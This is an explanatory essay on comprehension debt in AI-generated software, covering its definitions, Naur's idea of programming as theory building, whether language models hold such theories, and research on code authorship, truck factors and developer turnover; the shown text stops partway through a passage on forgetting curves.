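# Comprehension debt in AI-written software and research codebases

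## What comprehension debt is and how it differs from technical debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to repair and change it. Programmers started using the term in 2025, as AI tools began to produce code faster than the people responsible for it could read it. Some researchers call the same problem cognitive debt. Both names are modeled on technical debt, the older term for shortcuts in code that make later changes slower or riskier.

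An invented example shows how the gap opens. A small company runs an online shop with a codebase (all the source code and configuration files that make up the program) of 200,000 lines. Some customers receive the same refund twice, so a developer asks a coding agent, an AI that edits files, runs commands and corrects itself with little step-by-step direction, to fix the fault. The agent changes nine files and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the code gives the right results, and they all pass. The developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main codebase. A colleague does the code review, reading the changes to object to anything that looks wrong. The colleague has six other pull requests waiting, skims the nine files, finds them tidy and approves. The developer then merges the change into the main codebase.

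The fix stops the double refunds. Eight months later, the company starts selling in a second currency, and refunds in that currency fail. The developers trace the failure to the fix, which makes every refund wait for a record from another part of the system. Nobody can say why it waits or what would break if it didn't. The developer who asked for the fix remembers the complaint but nothing about the solution. A mental model of code is an understanding of what the parts do and how they affect each other, good enough to predict the effect of a change. Nobody on the team ever had one for this code, and they didn't need one until the company added the second currency.

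Programmers report similar surprises from their own projects. In *Comprehension Debt*, the blogger jduncan (2025) describes searching code for faults that AI agents could not fix, and once finding a whole section of middleware (code that connects other parts of a system) that worked well but had gone unnoticed. The developer Simon Willison (2026) had AI build whole features without reviewing how they worked, and got lost in his own projects.

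### The original debt metaphor

Ward Cunningham brought the word debt into programming in 1992, while working on WyCash, a program for managing financial portfolios. In a passage that the blogger chescosteve (2016) quotes, he compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite. Every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

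In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, Cunningham said that he had never been in favour of writing code poorly, though many people took the metaphor to mean that a team may write bad code now and tidy it up later. He meant that a team could ship early with a partial understanding of its problem, then learn from people's use of the software how it should have thought about the problem. The team repays the debt by refactoring the program to reflect what it has learned, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does, until the program looks as if the team had known what it was doing all along. If the team only adds features and never refactors, the program eventually contains no understanding of the problem, and interest on the debt takes up all the team's effort, so work stops.

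The correction had little effect. Fifteen years later, Schwarz (2024) made a set of slides, *The Debt Metaphor*, about the video to restore the original meaning. In common usage, the debt is a property of the code. *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2025) treats the principal as the work of modernising and refactoring, and the interest as the complexity that slows maintenance and raises the risk of failure until that work is done.

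Comprehension debt is closer to Cunningham's own idea of technical debt than to the common one. He worried about programs that did not yet reflect what their teams had learned, whereas comprehension debt builds up when a team does not fully understand the program it has. In both cases, the software does not match what its makers know, and this slows them down until they fix the mismatch.

### The newer terms

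Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, gave comprehension debt its name. Before developers can safely change code, they have to find out what it does, and often why it does it that way. Gorman (2025), in *Comprehension Debt*, defined the debt as the extra time this will take when they have to edit AI-generated code themselves. They have to do so when the AI cannot make the change. Gorman guessed in September 2025 that it could do so perhaps 70% of the time. Coding agents have improved a great deal since, so the figure is out of date, but the definition still applies as long as a person sometimes has to step in.

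The engineer Addy Osmani popularised a broader version. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code exists in a system and how much of it any human understands. Osmani therefore measures the debt in code, whereas Gorman measures it in hours. Osmani's main worry is false confidence. Developers notice technical debt because it gets in their way, for example through slow builds or a module that everyone dreads touching. But code that nobody understands may still look clean and pass its tests, and the usual measures of a team's output may look healthy.

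Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, prefers the term cognitive debt. In a February 2026 blog post, she described a student team in her entrepreneurship course that, by the seventh or eighth week, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey went through the project with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. They had lost what the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of the program, the knowledge that lets programmers explain it and change it sensibly. The example illustrates cognitive debt well but is weak evidence, because Storey allows that the code may also have been messy, and one team's experience cannot show how much each problem contributed.

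A week later Storey defined cognitive debt more precisely as the gap that builds up between a system's changing structure and the team's shared knowledge of how the system works, why it works that way and how to change it. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025) had already used the term for something different, a person's reduced mental engagement while working with AI.

Storey then developed the idea into a three-part model, which the magazine ACM Queue published in May 2026. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) adds intent debt, her term for goals, constraints and reasons that nobody wrote down or kept up to date.

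| | Technical debt | Cognitive debt | Intent debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it lies | In the code | In people | In missing or outdated specifications, decision records and tests |
| How it builds up | Implementation choices make later changes harder | Shared understanding erodes faster than the team renews it | The team records its goals and constraints poorly |
| What it limits | How the system can change | How well the team can reason about changes | Whether the system still does what its makers meant |

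Each kind of debt can make the others worse. Without a record of what a system is for, newcomers cannot understand it accurately. Developers who understand a system poorly make poor implementation decisions, which make the code harder to understand. The debts can also move in opposite directions. Storey thinks AI may well reduce technical debt, since it can refactor code and write tests, while the other two grow.

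Cognitive debt and intent debt can occur separately, as Storey (2026) explains in *The Missing Stop Sign*. A reader had asked her how intent could be lost if everyone on a project knows what they are doing and why. She compared the situation to the crossroads of rural Ireland, where she grew up. Many had no stop sign, which was fine for locals who knew who had right of way, but not for drivers from out of town. Similarly, a young company can have an excellent shared understanding and almost nothing written down. New employees, who lack that understanding, used to arrive only now and then. A coding agent lacks it at the start of every session, because it took no part in the conversations where the team settled things. The reverse also happens when the written record is complete and accurate, but the system has grown too complicated for people to understand.

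### How much understanding is enough

Osmani defines the debt as all the code that no human understands, which is awkward because it includes scripts that somebody runs once and deletes, and working code that nobody will ever need to open. To have no debt, a team would have to understand all of its code, which large teams have never managed.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, a review of practitioners' writing on the subject, avoid this by asking whether understanding is sufficient. They define the debt as the accumulated shortfall between the understanding available to a person or team and the understanding required for the software work they have to do now or later. Storey is a co-author, so this is more a refinement of her definition than an independent one. But Muhammad Ovais Ahmad of Karlstad University uses nearly the same wording in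 *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), which draws on students' diaries. He compares what a team knows about its codebase with what it needs to understand to maintain and modify it.

On this definition, one person's ignorance isn't necessarily a debt. Suppose the online shop has four developers. Amina knows the payment code, Bruno the search, Chen the phone app and Dita the servers. Bruno doesn't understand the payment code, but this hardly matters as long as Amina is around and has time to answer questions, and Bruno knows to ask her. Now Amina has an agent rewrite the refund code and merges the result without working through it. Bruno knows as much about refunds as he did before, but nobody on the team now understands the refund code. The debt is this missing understanding, which somebody will have to acquire when the shop adds the second currency.

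If Amina had left for another job instead, the team would be in much the same position, without any change to the code. The level of understanding the team needs can also rise while the code stays the same, for example if a new law changes the rules on refunds.

Ahmad distinguishes comprehension debt from knowledge silos. A silo means that knowledge is unevenly spread, whereas comprehension debt means that there is too little of it for what the system demands, however it is spread. Storey, however, lists dependence on one or a few people among the signs of cognitive debt. The two views fit together if a silo counts as a risk of comprehension debt. When only Amina understands payments, the team has enough understanding but would lose it if she resigned.

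Ahmad draws three contrasts with technical debt:

- Technical debt resides in artifacts such as code. Comprehension debt resides in people's heads.
- A team can inspect its technical debt. Its comprehension debt stays invisible until a task demands more understanding than the team has.
- Technical debt accrues through design shortcuts. Comprehension debt accrues when understanding lags behind the growth of the code.

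Comprehension debt is harder to find than technical debt, but teams can still check for it. No program can scan a codebase for what its developers do not know, but a team lead can ask two developers to explain a module, which is one of the audits that practitioners propose in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues. Storey lists other signs, such as developers who are reluctant to change a part of the system or whose changes have unexpected results. A team that never looks for comprehension debt will probably not find it until something breaks.

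### Where the debt metaphor works and where it fails

Most parts of a loan have a counterpart in comprehension debt. The principal is the learning the team skipped, meaning the hours of reading, tracing and asking it would need to understand the system as well as its work requires. The interest is the continuing trouble this causes until the team catches up. Repairs take longer, changes have surprising results, and newcomers find nobody who can explain the system. In the Software Engineering Radio episode *Jason Gorman on the Effective Use of AI for Software Development* (2026), Gorman said he suspected that faults in live software now take longer to fix partly because developers have to understand the code first.

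A team reduces comprehension debt by learning how its system works. Storey argues that refactoring the code is not enough because the knowledge a team has to restore is spread across people, documents, tests and conversations. Her suggestions include sessions in which developers explain code they did not write. An agent can produce pages of documentation in a minute, but they do not reduce the debt if nobody thinks them through, and they may lead the team to believe wrongly that it understands the system. The blogger jduncan tries to avoid the debt by making a "comprehension pass" before counting a complex AI-written feature as finished. This means tracing the logic until it is clear why it works, separately from looking for bugs.

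Time lost to code the team doesn't understand is the interest on comprehension debt. The debt itself shrinks only when someone comes to understand the code. Suppose two developers each spend an afternoon on the failing refunds. One pastes error messages into an agent until the failure goes away. The other reduces the debt by tracing the code until she can explain the wait, then telling the others.

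Comprehension debt can build up without anyone choosing it, and so without anyone knowing it is there. The debt metaphor is misleading here, because people decide to take out loans. Osmani argues that technical debt is usually a conscious trade-off, whereas comprehension debt builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another pull request was waiting. This overstates the difference. *Technical Debt*, a short article by the programmer Martin Fowler, separates deliberate technical debt from the inadvertent kind, so plenty of technical debt also begins without a decision. Some teams also choose comprehension debt. Storey's students wanted quick feedback on their business ideas and cared less about the state of the software, which she thinks was the right choice.

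A loan also has to be repaid, whereas some comprehension debt never causes a problem. If the company closes the shop before it adds the second currency, the missing understanding of refunds will have done no harm. The same is true of prototypes that a team throws away and code that runs unchanged until it is retired. Storey compares unrecorded intent to an interest-free loan, which is free only for a while. Comprehension debt may never cause harm, but the team cannot tell in advance which parts of the code will turn out this way. This makes it more like an uninsured risk than a loan, so leaving code unstudied can be sensible, especially if the code will be short-lived or a failure would do little damage.

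Comprehension debt can also grow after a team stops writing code, because people forget how the code works and people leave. This differs from a loan, which stays the same size if the borrower pays the interest and borrows no more.

Clean code can carry just as much comprehension debt as bad code, though the comparison with technical debt leads people to look for the problem in bad code. Ahmad points out that comprehension debt can accumulate while code quality is high and every test passes, and Storey makes the same point about code that would be easy to understand if anyone tried. Bad code does increase the principal, since it takes longer to learn, but a team that measures only code quality has not measured its comprehension debt.

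### Loss of skill is a separate problem

Comprehension debt can occur without the loss of programming ability that some people fear AI is causing, and vice versa, though discussions of AI and programming often conflate the two. An excellent developer who joined a company yesterday doesn't understand its codebase yet. A developer who has written almost no code unaided for two years may still know that codebase well because he was there when the team designed it. Comprehension debt belongs to a team and a particular codebase, so a developer who changes jobs leaves it behind, whereas a loss of skill would still affect their work at the next job.

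Comprehension debt and skill loss make each other worse. In *Rely On AI And Get Left Behind*, Gorman calls the combination a "double-whammy". A team that ships code faster than it can understand it builds up comprehension debt, and relying on AI to write the code also weakens the team's ability to understand any code.

### What AI changes

Programmers have always worked with code they did not understand. They use libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, without looking inside them, and they copy answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Gorman has watched developers submit code they had never run and paste in code from websites without reading it. Storey says the problem is old, as do Tavantzis and colleagues. One of Storey's readers, Michael Würsch, went further and argued that cognitive debt is simply a failure of engineering discipline, and that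 clear specifications, rigorous reviews and proper documentation should prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but replies that AI has made code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams now have to hold themselves back deliberately if their understanding is to keep up.

The change in speed is easiest to see in code review. When people wrote all the code, Osmani notes, a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior engineer could write it. Reading each other's changes was also one of the main ways knowledge of a codebase spread through a team. With AI, a junior engineer can generate code faster than a senior engineer can properly check it, so either the changes queue up or the reviewers start to skim. The speed also increases the amount of code that nobody understands. A developer who copied a snippet from a website added perhaps twenty such lines to code that somebody did understand,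 but an agent can write the surrounding code as well.

The other change is that the code may have no human author. Writing code by hand, even badly, forces a person to form some idea of what it is meant to do, so a team with handwritten code has usually had at least one member who understood each part at some point. A library also has human authors, even if they are strangers to the team. This is why people often describe AI-generated code, as O'Reilly's *Burnout and Cognitive Debt* also does, as legacy code from the day it is written, meaning that it resembles old code whose original developers have gone. A practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues compares an agent's session with a senior engineer who leaves the company. Some of the engineer's understanding survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, whereas whatever was in the session's context is lost when the session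 ends.

Cunningham advised teams to make their code reflect their thinking as well as they can when they ship software they only partly understand, so that whoever improves it later can see what they had in mind. The refund fix reflects no such thinking, because no person worked out why the refund should wait. A developer who plans a change in detail and argues with the agent about the design may still learn a good deal about it, and the team can keep a record of the session. But somebody had to do that thinking to write code by hand, and it is optional when an agent writes the code.

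## Programming as theory building

The idea that a program has a theory comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), which he had given as a lecture in Copenhagen the year before, he argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers gain, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He used "programming" to mean all the work of fitting a program to some activity in the world, including changing the program as that activity changes.

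### The compiler case

Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same programming language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Group A agreed to supply the annotated code, much written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

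Group B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its designs to group A for comment. In several major cases, the designs did not use facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the structure. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

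With group A's help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years on, a member of group A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur concluded that the code and documents had failed to convey group A's deeper insight into the design, even to a highly motivated team. But he doesn't report how long group B had worked with the compiler before making its proposals, so the group may just have needed more time.

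His other case supports the same conclusion. A company sold a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, and a few of its programmers had worked on the system full time for years. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites, who had the documentation and full guidance, regularly got stuck on problems that the company's programmers solved easily.

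### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur borrowed the word "theory" from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, having a theory means being prepared to do a range of things with it, including stating it, whereas people usually think of a theory as just a set of statements. Miller, in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, traces Ryle's view to his distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A person could know every fact about juggling and still be unable to juggle. Having a theory takes both kinds of knowledge. In Naur's example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics can state that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise similar cases.

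According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents:

1. She can relate the program to the world. For each part of the code, she can say what it corresponds to in the activity the program serves. For anything in that activity, she can say how the program deals with it, or why it doesn't need to.
2. She can justify each part of the program. Design rules and measurements may support her reasons, but she still has to judge that they apply here, and Naur thought this judgement rests in the end on direct, intuitive knowledge.
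3. She can respond well to demands for change, because she sees how a new demand resembles what the program already does.

Group B had trouble with the third. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce correct results. Some extend the design naturally and others are patches, and Naur held that only someone with the theory can tell them apart. Tests can't distinguish them because they check only the results.

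### Life, death and revival

Naur considers a program alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently.

Reviving a program means rebuilding its theory with a new team. Naur called this "strictly impossible" from documentation alone, but he thought new programmers would rarely have to start with no knowledge of the original team's theory. He still expected revival to be costly, and thought the new team might end up with a different theory that didn't quite fit the code. He preferred to let the new team discard the code and solve the problem from scratch, which he thought would cost no more and might cost less.

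Keeping the program alive is better. This requires newcomers to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as music students learn by playing under a teacher's guidance.

### Why documents might not be enough

Naur's argument against documents is spread over several sections of his paper. It can be set out like this:

1. To change a program well, a programmer has to recognise how a new demand resembles what the program already does.
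2. Nobody can reduce this recognition to rules, any more than they can write down criteria for recognising a face, a tune or the taste of a wine.
3. A reader can gain from a document only what its author managed to put into words.
4. Therefore no document can give a reader the ability to change the program well.

Naur's conclusion depends on the third premise, which he never states and which is the weakest of the three. Chess players improve their judgement by playing through recorded games, although the records contain only moves. Programmers can learn from worked examples in a similar way. Miller defends Naur by arguing that a description of a theory is never the theory itself, since having a theory means being able to do things. This is true, but it only shows that a document does not contain the ability. A reader may still develop that ability by using the document while working on the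 code.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Miller quotes, agreed that programming is theory building, but he thought better documentation could communicate everything people need to maintain and modify a program. In *Holding A Theory*, the blogger codepoetics interprets the compiler case in a way that supports Knuth. On this reading, group B had the same information as group A but didn't know which parts mattered for the task, so documentation that showed where to add new features might have prevented the patches. However, emptysqua.re's *programming as theory building* observes that design documents tend to record where a debate stopped rather than give a clear explanation.

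People also regularly work out theories of code they inherit. In a career of over 20 years, codepoetics found that employers prized the ability to quickly form a working picture of an unfamiliar system. Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, agrees with most of Naur's paper but thinks he overstated the case for rewriting, at least for large programs. Naur could reply that people who inherit code usually get some help from colleagues or arrive at a theory that differs from the original, but a different theory is good enough if it lets them repair and change the program. The weaker claim that rebuilding a theory is slow and uncertain still stands, and the idea of comprehension debt depends only on that claim.

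Naur also treated the theory as something in each programmer's mind, whereas Storey describes fragments of it spread among many developers, sometimes thousands. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), which draws on interviews about scientific software, reports that people who know different things, such as the science, the code or the day-to-day operation, develop the theory together, partly through shared objects such as source code and issues (written reports of faults and requests). A program can therefore be partly dead if the people who understood one part of it have left.

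### A rule with its reason outside the code

Suppose the online shop with the refund problem also sells subscriptions. When a bank declines a monthly payment, the program retries it later, but stops after 15 attempts in 30 days. Nothing in the code explains the reason for this limit.

The reason is the card networks' rules. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020), a notice to banks and payment processors, allowed up to 15 new attempts in 30 days after a decline that might be temporary, and none if the bank would never approve the payment. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists Visa's fee for each excess attempt as $0.10 within a country and $0.25 across borders. A shop that made ten excess attempts on each of 10,000 cards would owe at least $10,000.

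A developer who thinks the limit of 15 was somebody's guess might raise it to 40 to collect more payments. The tests would pass once she changed the number in them too, and the shop would be charged the fees later. Suppose the shop also starts to accept Mastercard, which allows 10 attempts in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days, according to the help page *When can I retry a declined transaction?* A developer who has the theory knows that the card network sets the limit, so she gives each network a separate limit in the code, while a developer without the theory might apply Visa's limit to every card.

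The example supports Naur, since the code doesn't contain the reason. It also supports Knuth, since a one-line comment naming Visa's rule would be enough for a newcomer to handle Mastercard correctly. But the comment can go out of date. On 19 May 2025 Visa raised the limit to 20 and began counting customer-initiated attempts separately from merchant-initiated ones. TabaPay's *Transaction Integrity* accordingly lists the fee as starting at the 21st attempt. The shop's program would still stop after 15 attempts, and its tests would still pass.

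This is a difficulty for Monperrus (2026), who claims the opposite of Naur in *Knowledge as Code*. He considers code the best medium for knowledge that has ever existed, because a machine can check the knowledge in it, and he expects tests to fail when that knowledge becomes outdated. But a test of the retry rule compares the program with a number that a developer typed, not with Visa's rulebook. Monperrus accepts that goals and reasons can't be executed. They have to go into comments and other text, which no test checks.

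### Four routes to a theory

For Naur, building a program and building a theory of it were the same thing, so he had little reason to ask whether its programmers had one. With AI, the two can happen separately, and a developer can learn the retry rule in at least four ways, each requiring different things of her.

| Route | What she has to work out | What she can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule herself | How many attempts to allow, over what period, what counts as the same payment, and where to keep the count | Why the limit is 15, if she copies the number from somewhere |
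| Directing an AI in small steps | What to ask for next, and whether each result is what she wanted | Any detail she leaves open and the AI fills in |
| Reviewing the AI's finished change | Whether the code looks right and matches its description | What else the AI could have done, and what it left out |
| Asking the AI to explain the code | What to ask, and what the answer means | Whether the answer is true, and how to apply it to a new problem |

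Writing code demands the most of a programmer, but it doesn't guarantee a theory of the whole program. The programmers who ruined the compiler's structure wrote their additions by hand. They presumably understood those additions without understanding the design they were adding to.

People also learn something about a program by directing an AI to write it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants understood code they had generated with AI better than code they had never seen, but less well than code they had written. How much people learn probably depends on how much they request at a time. Someone who asks for a retry counter, then a time limit, then a list of declines that rule out another attempt has to think about each of these, which a request for "sensible retries" doesn't require.

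Reviewing agents' code works best for people who already have a theory of the system. Goedecke runs two or three agents at once and rejects about 80% of what they produce because it doesn't fit his theory. He checks the rest carefully and uses about half of it. A reviewer without a theory can only judge whether the code looks reasonable.

A good theory can also go out of date while its owner reviews and approves the changes. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, imagines an engineer who built a payment service's retry logic three years ago. To prevent double charges, the service gives each payment a key and refuses a second payment with the same key. Over six months, she approves a series of AI-generated changes, and then customers start being charged twice. Her knowledge of the old system leads her straight to the check on the keys, but it works correctly. The fault is in one of the changes,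 which moved the step that creates the key, so every retry now gets a new key and passes as a new payment.

Ginac calls this divergence, and distinguishes it from non-construction, where nobody ever forms a theory. He presents the story as an illustration and has not tested how often either happens. If he is right, AI also disrupts Naur's way of keeping programs alive, because the experienced people who would teach newcomers are themselves losing track of the code. Starting afresh now takes little effort, but it no longer helps much either if an AI rewrites the program, because people skip the thinking that made Naur recommend it.

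Asking the AI for an explanation demands the least of a developer. Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building"*, quotes Ryle's comparison with a farmer who can stroll along a path once it exists, but who had to dig and fetch gravel to make it. A developer who reads an AI's account of the retry rule is strolling along a path she didn't make. She may be able to repeat the account without seeing what to do about Mastercard. She will learn more if she predicts how the program will treat a new case and then runs it to check.

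The explanation may also be wrong about why the code was written that way. An AI that finds the number 15 may recognise it as Visa's old limit, but unless somebody recorded why the shop chose that number, its explanation is a guess.

### Whether a language model has a theory

Dave argues that language models cannot have a theory in Ryle's sense. People form theories by doing the work, whereas a model trains on the text that the work leaves behind, and nobody can recover the theory from that text. He considers a model's apparent ability to explain a program and answer questions about it to be an illusion. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, adds that a model does not change during a session, and that its apparent memory is earlier text that the software feeds back into it. Burke concludes that if Naur is right, the programmer has to hold the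 whole theory.

Goedecke thinks agents do build theories, because their logs show them forming a hypothesis about how the code works, testing it and revising it. Agents sometimes beat him when he races them to find a fault, and he doesn't believe anything could debug a million lines of code without a theory. He is more cautious about treating working changes as evidence, since the agents might be reusing theories of similar programs from their training data.

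Dave's distinction between having a theory and appearing to have one is hard to reconcile with Ryle. In Future of Coding's *reading together* (2025), an archived online discussion, Miller points out that Ryle reduced a theory to dispositions, meaning what a person is prepared to do, rather than treating it as something in the person's head. On that view, reliably doing Naur's three things would be enough for a system to have the theory. Miller nevertheless writes in an essay that only humans can have one.

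Naur also thought that theories were bound to human beings, because he believed no set of rules could capture the similarities a programmer has to recognise. This argument applies to machines that follow written rules, but language models learn from examples. Computers can now recognise faces, one of Naur's examples, without anyone having written down the criteria.

Coding agents also learn about a program by running it and seeing what happens, not only by reading text that people wrote. Monperrus analysed records of 29,260 pieces of agent work and found that about one line of code in four was a probe, meaning code written to find something out. The records all come from his own projects, so the share may be different elsewhere.

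A better question is therefore which of the three abilities an agent has, and for which parts of a program. An agent that has traced the retry code may well be able to describe it accurately and change it neatly, but it can justify the 15 only if it has access to the reason for that value. Goedecke leaves open whether agents can form working theories of very unusual programs.

He thinks a bigger problem is that agents cannot keep their theories, so every session begins in the situation Naur thought so unpromising. A theory that lasts only one session is still useful, because it makes a well-fitting change more likely and lets the developer question the agent and learn from the answers. The next agent can also build a new theory in minutes, where a person might need weeks, but it may not be the same theory. A long series of changes, each sensible under the theory of its own session, could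 leave a program in the state of the compiler after ten years.

One remedy is to leave more of the theory where the next session will find it. Monperrus argues that it has to be mainly in the code, with tests to check it, but 33 of the 41 projects in his workspace that agents wrote entirely have no tests. Burke has built a programming language, notlob, that keeps explanation, code and tests in one file. He took the idea from Knuth's literate programming, in which the programmer writes code and an essay about it as a single text. Burke has not yet measured whether this helps people or agents. In the shop's case, such a file could cite Visa's notice next to the number 15, so the next developer or agent would know where to look up the current limit.

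## What developer turnover and code ownership suggest about AI authors

Long before AI wrote any of their code, software teams worried about losing the people who understood it. Researchers could hardly test every developer on every file, so to measure the risk they turned to version control, the system that stores each saved set of changes (a commit) with its date and the name of the person who made it. An authorship metric uses these records to infer who understands which code. If these metrics worked for AI-written code, a team could estimate much of its comprehension debt from records it already keeps.

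### From commits to a truck factor

A common choice is Degree of Authorship (DOA), a metric that Thomas Fritz and colleagues developed. It gives a developer a score for one file:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA (first authorship) is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to the file, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Creating a file adds as much to the developer's score as nearly seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it less than the one before because of the logarithm (ln).

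Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used DOA to estimate a project's truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave most of the project without anyone who knows it. The name comes from the grim question of how many of them a truck would have to hit. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. List the project's source files, leaving out documentation and libraries that other people wrote.
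2. Merge the names and email addresses that belong to the same person.
3. Trace the changes to each file, including changes of name.
4. Decide who the authors of each file are. An author needs a DOA of at least 3.293, and more than 75% of the highest DOA that anyone has for that file.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, and repeat until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The number of developers removed is the truck factor.

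The two thresholds were chosen by inspecting 120 files and comparing the results with a ranking of developers by how many lines each had last edited. Both measures come from version control, so the comparison could show that they identified the same author for a file, but not that the author understood it.

Of 133 popular projects on GitHub, 45 had a truck factor of one and 42 had a truck factor of two, together about two-thirds of the total. Linux had the highest, at 57. The result can depend heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, scored 250 with its thousands of installation recipes and 2 without them.

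Avelino and colleagues also asked the projects' developers whether the estimates were right. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the algorithm had found the main authors, but only 53% at least partly agreed that losing these people would put the project in trouble. Most of those who disagreed thought somebody else could take over. A developer of the programming language Clojure objected that once code is old enough, even its author has to look at it afresh.

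### What happens when developers leave

Some projects lose all the developers counted in their truck factor. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 popular GitHub projects, treating developers as gone if they had made no commits for at least a year. They found 315 projects that had lost all their main developers, of which 128 (41%) recovered by gaining at least one new main developer. One person was enough in 86% of the recoveries. In about half of the recoveries, all the new main developers had contributed to the project before the loss.

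Of these rescuers, 33 responded to the survey. More than half had stepped in because they used the software themselves. The obstacles they mentioned most were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the main codebase. Hardly any complained that the code was hard to understand. This suggests that people can rebuild a program's theory without its original authors more often than Naur expected. But the survey could not include anyone who had tried to understand an abandoned project and given up, so it probably understates the difficulty.

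*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) measured the effect of ordinary turnover on Google's Chrome browser and on a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. The researchers assigned every line of code to the person who had last edited it, and counted a file as abandoned once at least 90% of its lines belonged to people who had left. At Avaya, the median number of files abandoned per quarter was 130 and the mean was 209. They estimated that in the worst 5% of quarters the loss would average 797 files, 3.8 times the mean. They had only eight quarters of Avaya data, so this estimate depends on the curve they fitted.

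In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including the open-source version of Chrome. They again found many small losses and a few very large ones. The worst quarters averaged between 1.9 and 11.4 times the mean. In seven of the eight projects, at least 25% of abandoned files were still abandoned two years later.

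The people who take over abandoned files usually know the project already. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021), a review of the work on Chrome and Avaya, reports that 81% of those who took over a file at Avaya had at least a year's experience, as did 54% at Chrome. Newcomers in their first quarter on Chrome adopted 16% of its abandoned files. When Rigby and colleagues used past collaboration to predict who would take over a file, they named the right person 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% at Chrome. Having such successors available reduced the expected knowledge loss by up to 15%.

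They also found that simple truck-factor calculations exaggerate the danger. Nassif and Robillard suggest this may be because the developers who have put the most into a project are the least likely to leave it.

### Ownership and faults

Counts of abandoned files do not show whether abandoning them did any harm. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared who had changed each component of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with how often it failed. They defined a minor contributor as a developer who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component, according to *Week 8 Status* (2015), a post by Software Archeology @ RIT, a research group that adapted the method. Components with many minor contributors tended to have more faults before and after release. The share of changes made by a component's main owner was also related to its faults.

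The result has not held up well elsewhere. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), by members of the same team, had already found that the strength of the relationship varied between Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox. Foucault and colleagues then applied Bird's method to seven open-source projects and found no significant correlation after allowing for module size, according to *Revisiting Code Authorship in Large FLOSS Projects* (Pilone, Raglianti and colleagues, 2026). Large modules tend to have more contributors and more faults, which could produce the correlation even if the contributors' knowledge made no difference.

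Even if the Windows result were solid, it would be a poor guide to AI-written code. A module written entirely by one agent has a single owner and no minor contributors. This would be the safest arrangement according to the Windows findings, but it may also be the one in which the team knows least about the code.

### How quickly programmers forget their own code

Authors also forget code they wrote. For *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues invited 722 developers from ten GitHub projects to choose a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rate how well they knew it from 1 to 9. They compared the 60 usable answers with the commit records. Familiarity correlated with the number of days on which a developer had committed to the file (0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and with the share of its current lines they had written (0.55).

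Developers' familiarity with a file did not correlate with how closely they tracked other people's changes to it (0.04). This is discouraging for teams that hope to stay familiar with a codebase by following agents' changes. But some participants may have taken "tracking" to mean glancing at notifications, and the researchers would have expected a correlation if the developers had reviewed the code.

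To estimate the speed of forgetting, they used a curve from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/s)

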